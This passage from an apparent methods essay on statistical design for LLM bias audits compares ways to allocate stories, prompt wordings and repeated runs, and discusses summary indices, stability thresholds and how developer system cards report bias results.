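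### Why more cells do not replace more articles

GPF-LiveNews scores mainly with fixed software instead of a language model, but the same limit applies. TF-IDF gives a higher score to a model that often repeats identity labels, and adding more stories will not correct that.

To see what each addition achieves, suppose the standard deviations are 0.010 for models' reactions to a story, 0.010 for their reactions to a cell, 0.004 for disagreement between scorers and 0.030 for the remaining variation of a single cell. The formula then gives:

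| Design | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 4 articles, 42 cells each, 1 scorer | 0.019 |
| 4 articles, 84 cells each, 1 scorer | 0.019 |
| 4 articles, 42 cells each, 2 scorers | 0.017 |
| 8 articles, 42 cells each, 1 scorer | 0.016 |
| Unlimited articles, 42 cells each, 1 scorer | 0.012 |

Doubling either the cells or the articles doubles the number of prompts, but doubling the cells lowers the minimum detectable difference by only 4%, while doubling the articles lowers it by 17%. Adding a second scorer requires no new answers because it can score the saved ones.

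Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows how adding matches without adding judges or prompts can mislead. In a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, Messing estimated a score with one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time, less often than with 100 matches, because the interval kept narrowing around the result for that one judge and prompt.

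### How prompt design changes bias rankings

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) measured how much a bias score depends on the prompt. It tested eight models with 200 statements about stereotypes and 401 prompt templates, which produced 641,600 responses. The templates varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the person or institution said to hold the belief, and the tone.

In a separate test, they asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, using five equivalent wordings such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" The answer changed at least once for 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement.

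Some of those changes would have happened without any rewording, even though the temperature was zero. On a matched subset of 320 combinations, the answer changed in 6.3% over three identical calls and in 10.5% over three different wordings. The difference of about four percentage points is significant if the combinations are independent, but the interval includes zero when the analysis accounts for their coming from only eight models.

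Changing the task format had a larger effect on rankings. Gan and colleagues converted the 200 statements into four formats modelled on existing bias tests. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models, nine reversed order at least once across the formats. For example, GPT-5.4 chose the stereotyped answer 7 percentage points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in one format and 24 points more often in another. Some of the other reversals involved nearly tied models, but in five of the nine pairs, the interval for the difference between the models was entirely above zero in at least one format and entirely below it in another.

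Gan and colleagues then asked how best to allocate 200 responses per model. They repeatedly drew samples from their existing data and compared the results with the average over 360 templates in 18 conditions. A ranking inversion occurs when a sample ranks two models in the opposite order from the full average.

| How the 200 responses were spread | Average error (percentage points) | Ranking inversions |
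|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| Equal weight for each of the 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

With one template, about six of the 28 pairs were in the wrong order on average, compared with one or two when the responses were spread out. Careful balancing was hardly better than random choice. The error fell steadily as the number of conditions rose, from 10.63 points with one to 6.28 with four and 3.80 with nine. The full average is only a reference, because it gives every condition equal weight and real users may write some kinds of prompt far more often than others.

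Messing found much smaller effects of wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, differences between prompts explained 2.7% of the error variance, and the choice of questions mattered most. On a safety benchmark, differences between judges mattered most, and wording alone explained less than 0.5%. The two results are compatible because Messing's paraphrases kept the task and answer format the same, while Gan and colleagues also changed roles, tone and tasks. One MMLU prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off, and Messing excluded it. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the error variance to 70%.

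GPF-LiveNews fits this pattern, since paraphrasing its prompts hardly changed the overall average. But the average over all models could stay the same even if individual models changed rank.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose an auditor can run at most 12 sets of 294 prompts per model. Assume that the effect of a story on a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.010, the effect of a particular prompt wording has a standard deviation of 0.006, and the noise in one batch average has a standard deviation of 0.003. The scorer is the same throughout, so the calculation leaves out its error.

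| Use of the 12 sets | Story | Wording | Noise | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 stories, 1 wording, 3 runs each | 25 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.022 |
| 12 stories, 1 wording, 1 run each | 8.3 | 36 | 0.75 | 0.019 |
| 4 stories, 3 wordings, 1 run each | 25 | 12 | 0.75 | 0.017 |
| 12 stories, a different wording for each | 8.3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.010 |

The middle columns give each source's contribution to the error variance, in millionths. The last design halves the minimum detectable difference compared with the first at the same cost. Its real advantage is larger, because the first design has only four stories and a factor of 1.96 is too small for so few. For each story, every model must get the same wording, so that the story and wording effects the models share still cancel.

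Noise contributes the same amount in every row because the total number of runs is the same. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar result for judge models, in which adding items at a fixed budget reduces the variance between items while the main part of the noise between calls stays constant. In Anand's calculations, one run per question was best at every budget examined.

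Repeated runs are more useful when the set of questions is fixed. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference between two typical models on this test is about 8 percentage points in a paired comparison of single answers, and 2 to 4 points after averaging many answers to each problem. Messing's best plan for MMLU used all the available questions before adding new wordings, which roughly halved the error compared with keeping one wording. An auditor who tests models on news stories can keep adding new ones.

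Measuring the noise floor still takes a few repeats, but they don't have to cover every cell. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that repeats only selected tasks and calculates the interval from the disagreements between runs. The interval narrows when the repeats agree.

The best split depends on variances that differ between models and tests. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, also recommend estimating these variances explicitly. Messing suggests a small pilot that combines several values of each factor. For a live-news audit, the pilot could use six stories, three wordings and two runs, which makes 36 sets of 294 prompts per model. A smaller pilot could use only a few of the 42 cells, because its purpose is to find the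 largest source of error before the main audit.

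## What a report of average sensitivity and stability should contain

Gemini-3.1-pro-preview and Claude-3.5-sonnet both average 0.061 in GPF-LiveNews, so an audit that published only averages would make them look alike. The table below gives a fuller report for each model, using the figures Haque and colleagues published. The intervals use the t and chi-squared distributions for four batches.

| Line of the report | Gemini-3.1-pro-preview | Claude-3.5-sonnet | Status |
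|---|---|---|---|
| Mean sensitivity | 0.061 | 0.061 | Published |
| 95% interval for the mean | 0.004 to 0.118 | 0.047 to 0.075 | Calculated |
| Cross-batch standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.009 | Published |
| 95% interval for the standard deviation | 0.020 to 0.134 | 0.005 to 0.034 | Calculated |
| Number of batches | 4 | 4 | Published |
| Average for each batch | Missing | Missing | Not published |
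| Worst batch | 0.079 to 0.115 | 0.066 to 0.075 | Limits calculated |
| Noise floor | Missing (0.014 over all models) | Missing (0.014 over all models) | Not published by model |
| Coverage | 168 of 168 cells | 168 of 168 cells | Published |
| Highest cells | Missing (Google's policy prompts average 0.083) | Missing (Anthropic's average 0.072) | Not published by model |
| Model version | Name only | Name only | Partly published |
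| Dates | Accessed 9 March 2026, batches undated | Accessed 9 March 2026, batches undated | Partly published |

The limits for the worst batch follow from the mean and standard deviation. If $a_{\max}$ is the highest of $n$ batch averages, then

$$\bar{s} + \frac{\text{StdNews}}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; a_{\max} \;\le\; \bar{s} + \frac{(n-1)\,\text{StdNews}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The limits apply when all the stories but one have the same score. The lower limit is for the case where the remaining story scores far below the others, and the upper limit is for the case where it scores far above them. The two models' ranges do not overlap, so Gemini's worst batch must have been higher than Claude's. This remains true if the published standard deviations use the divisor $n$.

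The batch averages and highest cells could be added from the score tables that Haque and colleagues released, without collecting new answers from the models. A noise floor for each model might need new runs, which are possible only while the vendors still offer the models.

A report should give the exact version of each model. Haque and colleagues list one model only as "3.5-sonnet", while *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) uses names such as claude-sonnet-4-20250514, which identify a single release. The test needs a version too, because a new list of identities or new scoring code can change a score when the model has not changed. Haque and colleagues plan to label future releases of their data with the collection date, prompts, identities, scoring code and date of access.

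A report should give the direction of the difference for the highest cells, wherever the answers have one. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate how urgently children in an emergency department needed care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They then added one detail about the patient or the hospital to each case. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B changed its rating in 18.8% of cases when the detail was stable housing and in 18.2% when it was homelessness. Nearly all the changes for stable housing made the rating less urgent, while most of those for homelessness made it more urgent. Without the direction, the two details would seem to have had the same effect.

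### Reading the plot of mean against standard deviation

Haque and colleagues plot 16 models with mean sensitivity on the horizontal axis and cross-batch standard deviation on the vertical axis. Dividing the plot at a mean of 0.050, the study's overall average, and a standard deviation of 0.010 gives four corners:

| Corner | How the answers behave | Models | Where reviewers should start |
|---|---|---|---|
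| Lower left | Differ little between identities on every story | GPT-5, Claude-opus-4.6 and six others | A random sample of answers, and stories where groups need different answers |
| Lower right | Differ more between identities, by a similar amount on every story | Claude-3.5-sonnet, Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | The highest cells, compared across stories |
| Upper left | Differ little on most stories and a lot on a few | None | The worst story, run again |
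| Upper right | Differ more on average, by an amount that depends on the story | Gemini-2.5-flash, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview and four others | The worst story, then the highest cells |

A model with a high but stable score will probably show the same pattern on any news story, so reviewers can learn a lot from reading one or two. If the company then changes the model's instructions, it can check the effect on almost any story.

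A model with a low average but erratic scores needs a different review, because a story picked at random will probably show nothing unusual. Reviewers have to find the story with the high score and rerun it to see whether the score was noise. They should also check whether the vendor changed the model on the day of the original run. If the high score persists, they can test similar stories to find out what triggers it.

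The plot's caption marks the lower left as "better", but in the text Haque and colleagues call the models there the most desirable "from a stability standpoint". This narrower claim is easier to defend because neither axis measures whether the answers are correct or appropriate.

A positive control, which is a change to the prompt that ought to change the answer, can show whether a model in the lower left is ignoring information it should use. Aljohani and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on triage cases, and it changed its rating for only 4.6% of the added demographic details. When they added that the child was having a seizure on arrival, it gave a more urgent rating in every case. A news audit could include a story about a cut to disability benefits and check that disabled users get different information.

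The dividing lines are a matter of choice, and some models are too close to them to classify. Claude-3-haiku falls in the upper right with a standard deviation of 0.011, but the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.006 to 0.041. Claude-3.5-sonnet's interval for the mean includes the dividing line at 0.050, so the model could belong on the left. Error bars in both directions would show this uncertainty.

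A sloping line may work better than a horizontal one, because the standard deviation tends to rise with the mean. Models with the same ratio of standard deviation to mean lie on a straight line through the origin, and five of the 16 models would lie above the line for a ratio of 0.2.

### How many valid scores are enough

Haque and colleagues list standard deviations only for models with at least 300 valid scores out of 336. Three complete batches give only 252 scores, so every listed model must have results from all four batches. That is a sensible minimum for a statistic that compares batches.

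The rule still allows large gaps within a batch. A model can be missing 36 scores, or 18 cells if each lacks both scores, and all 18 could come from the same story. If they covered the three prompt types with the highest averages (policy and action, possible bias, and impact), the batch's average would fall from 0.050 to 0.044, based on the study's averages. That change is larger than the lowest published standard deviations. None of the 16 listed models has a gap this large, but a minimum for each batch, such as 38 of 42 cells, would prevent one.

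The number of scores also does not show how many stories they came from. In the separate test of 41 models, 27 have results for only one story, while the other 14 have enough for at least eight. The single-story models average 0.040 and the others 0.061, and the 12 lowest averages in the table are all from single-story models.

That one story might produce low scores in any model. Model size could also explain part of the gap, because every model with more than about 30 billion parameters was tested on only one story. Haque and colleagues warn against using this table to evaluate the models. A report should therefore give the number of stories and the number of cells with every average.

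### Four ways to combine the figures

A company that has to choose one model may want to reduce the report to a single number, but which number it uses can decide which model it chooses. Suppose model G scores 0.047 on five stories and 0.053 on five others, while model H scores 0.030 on nine stories and 0.120 on the tenth. The company would choose H if it compared averages (0.039 for H, 0.050 for G) and G if it compared highest scores (0.120 for H, 0.053 for G).

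| Summary | Model G | Model H | Model with the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.050 | 0.039 | H |
| Standard deviation | 0.003 | 0.028 | G |
| Mean plus one standard deviation | 0.053 | 0.067 | G |
| Worst batch | 0.053 | 0.120 | G |
| Share of batches above 0.045 | 100% | 10% | H |
| Share of batches above 0.060 | 0% | 10% | G |

**Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation.** This index adds $k$ standard deviations to the mean, so someone has to choose $k$. Model H has the lower index if $k$ is below about 0.43, and model G has the lower index if $k$ is above that. The choice also affects the rankings of real models. Gemini-2.0-flash-lite has the highest mean of the 16 models in GPF-LiveNews, but only the second-highest index with $k = 1$ and the fourth-highest with $k = 2$. With $k = 2$, its index is lower than that of Gemini-3.1-pro-preview, whose mean is a quarter lower.

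The index can also get worse when a model's score improves. If a model scores 0.050 on all ten stories, its index is 0.050 for any $k$. If its score on one story falls to 0.010, the mean drops to 0.046, but the standard deviation rises from zero to 0.013. With $k = 1$, the index rises to 0.059. If $n$ batches have equal scores, lowering one score raises the index whenever $k$ is greater than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.32 for ten batches.

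The worst batch is the one with the highest average score. That average is easy to understand and never rises when a score falls, but it tends to grow as auditors add stories. If batch averages are normally distributed, the highest is expected to be about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean with four batches and 2.2 with 50, so a model tends to look worse when auditors test it more thoroughly. Companies should compare worst batches only when both models received the same stories.

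OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) handles this in one safety test by stating the number of attempts. OpenAI ran automated attackers that tried to get harmful help from the model over several messages. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$ attempts. An auditor could report the worst of $n$ batches in the same way.

The **share of batches above a limit** is useful to a company whose staff read every story above a certain score, because it predicts their workload. It depends heavily on the limit, as models G and H show, and it is imprecise in small audits. If none of four random stories exceeds the limit, the true share could still be as high as 53%, using a one-sided 95% confidence bound. If none of 50 does, the bound falls to about 6%.

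Reporting the mean and standard deviation separately avoids choosing how to combine them, but leaves the company to decide how much each matters. A company that knows how it will use the model can judge this better than an auditor who doesn't. Including the batch averages would let the company calculate any of the other summaries.

### The case for and against a single index

In HALF, Mekky and colleagues combined results from 12 datasets into a fairness score from 0 to 100, where higher is fairer. They gave datasets on medicine, law, hiring and mental health a weight of 3, those on education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2, and those on news summaries and chatbots a weight of 1.

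The argument for such an index is that people choosing a model will combine the results anyway, often with equal weights. Equal weights count a biased news summary as much as a biased medical decision. HALF at least makes the weights explicit, and a company can change them. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that the weights involve judgement. For example, they place translation in the middle group but would treat medical translation as a severe risk.

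Looking only at the total can mislead someone with a particular use in mind, such as a law firm. Claude 4 had the highest total, 60.7, but scored only 0.28 out of 1 on a dataset of legal cases. LLaMA-3.2-1B came seventh of eight overall but scored 0.75 on the same dataset.

Mekky and colleagues report that harm weighting changes the ranking substantially, with GPT-4.1 falling from second place on the unweighted score, but their table does not support this. For all eight models, the "unweighted" score matches the result on a single dataset, BBQ, multiplied by 100. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth on both the plain average of the 12 datasets and the weighted score. Weighting only swaps second place with third and seventh with eighth. Readers can find this error by checking the individual scores, which is a good reason to publish them with any index.

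Neither sensitivity nor stability measures harm, which is a further problem with combining them into an index. HALF's weights are debatable, but they at least refer to the harm a biased answer could cause. Until human reviewers measure how often high or unstable scores accompany harmful answers, there is little basis for deciding how much weight to give sensitivity or stability.

### Should an audit exclude unstable models?

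Some auditors test a model for bias only if its answers are repeatable. Aljohani and colleagues ran each of their ten models five times on the same 352 cases, with random sampling switched off. Seven models gave every case the same rating in all five runs. MedGemma-4B-PT did so for only 3.72% of cases, and the researchers excluded it from the bias results.

Their reason was that noise could look like sensitivity to the added details. Two runs of MedGemma-4B-PT agreed only 27.6% of the time and differed by an average of 1.52 levels. Picking one of the five levels at random would give 20% agreement and an average difference of 1.6 levels, so the model was only slightly more consistent than random guessing. Aljohani and colleagues do not explain why its answers varied so much without random sampling.

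Repeated runs on the same input show whether noise could explain a model's rating changes. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed its rating for 71.7% of the added demographic details, usually by more than one level. MedGemma-4B-PT would have changed about 72% of its ratings with no added detail. The rates are almost equal, but the larger model gave the same rating in every repeated run, so noise cannot explain its changes. Aljohani and colleagues did not test neutral additions of similar length, so the larger model's changes may partly reflect the extra text rather than its content.

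Exclusion removes the least reliable model from the results that people are most likely to read. MedGemma-4B-PT is in the table of repeated runs but not in the bias tables, although nearly random triage would be dangerous for every patient. Someone who read only the bias tables might assume that nobody had tested it.

Bias can still be measured when ratings are noisy. Even if the excluded model's ratings were independent random picks, the average shift between one run of all 352 cases with an added detail and one run without it would have a standard error of about 2/√352, or 0.11 levels. This comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a consistent shift of 0.3 levels. MedGemma-27B-IT, which stayed in the audit, shifted by an average of 0.54 levels toward less urgent care across all the added details. The audit could probably have detected a shift of that size in the excluded model too.

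A better approach is to keep an unstable model in every table, marked as having failed the stability check, and to report its noise floor in place of a bias rank. Auditors should set the threshold before they see the results. The choice of threshold hardly mattered in the triage audit, because the next least consistent model gave identical ratings in 97.8% of cases. In GPF-LiveNews, the standard deviations range from 0.004 to 0.041 without such a large gap, so an auditor could exclude an inconvenient model by moving the threshold slightly.

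### What developers report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes BBQ results for Mythos 5.1. The model correctly answered 100% of ambiguous questions and 89.9% of those with enough information to answer. Its bias scores were 0.03% and −0.91%, where zero means its errors do not lean toward or away from stereotypes. Anthropic gives each result as a single figure, without an interval, results from repeated runs or separate scores for social groups.

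Anthropic also highlights the best score in each column. For bias on ambiguous questions, this ranks Claude Opus 5 (0.02%) ahead of Mythos 5.1 (0.03%). Anthropic notes under the table that the highlighting ignores the margin of error, but does not give the margin there.

Other safety tests in the same document do have margins of error. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model responded appropriately 60% of the time and its predecessor 54%, each with a margin of 14 percentage points. These margins let readers see that the difference may be due to chance.

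Anthropic tested political bias with 1,350 pairs of prompts with opposing views. The share of even-handed responses rose from 94.9% for Mythos 5 to 98.3% for Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic gives no interval for either figure in the text. It does say that the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for attempts to persuade the user. The pairs cover only 150 topics, with nine tasks for each, so an interval should treat the topics as clusters.

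No section title in the first nine chapters of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra mentions bias or fairness. OpenAI does give 95% confidence intervals for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and notes that its evaluations are "subject to some variation".

Both cards date from September 2026. Newer models followed in November, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The September cards show that both companies already calculate uncertainty for some safety tests. Anthropic could calculate an interval for its BBQ scores from the answers it already has, but it would need to rerun some of the questions to estimate a noise floor.

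Regulators could require such figures without deciding what score counts as fair. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness depends on context and that general-purpose AI serves too many contexts for one definition of a fair outcome. It proposes specifying processes for providers and deployers to follow. Under such a rule, a provider could publish its model's noise floor and the date of every update, and a company that uses the model for news could publish its scores for each batch of stories.
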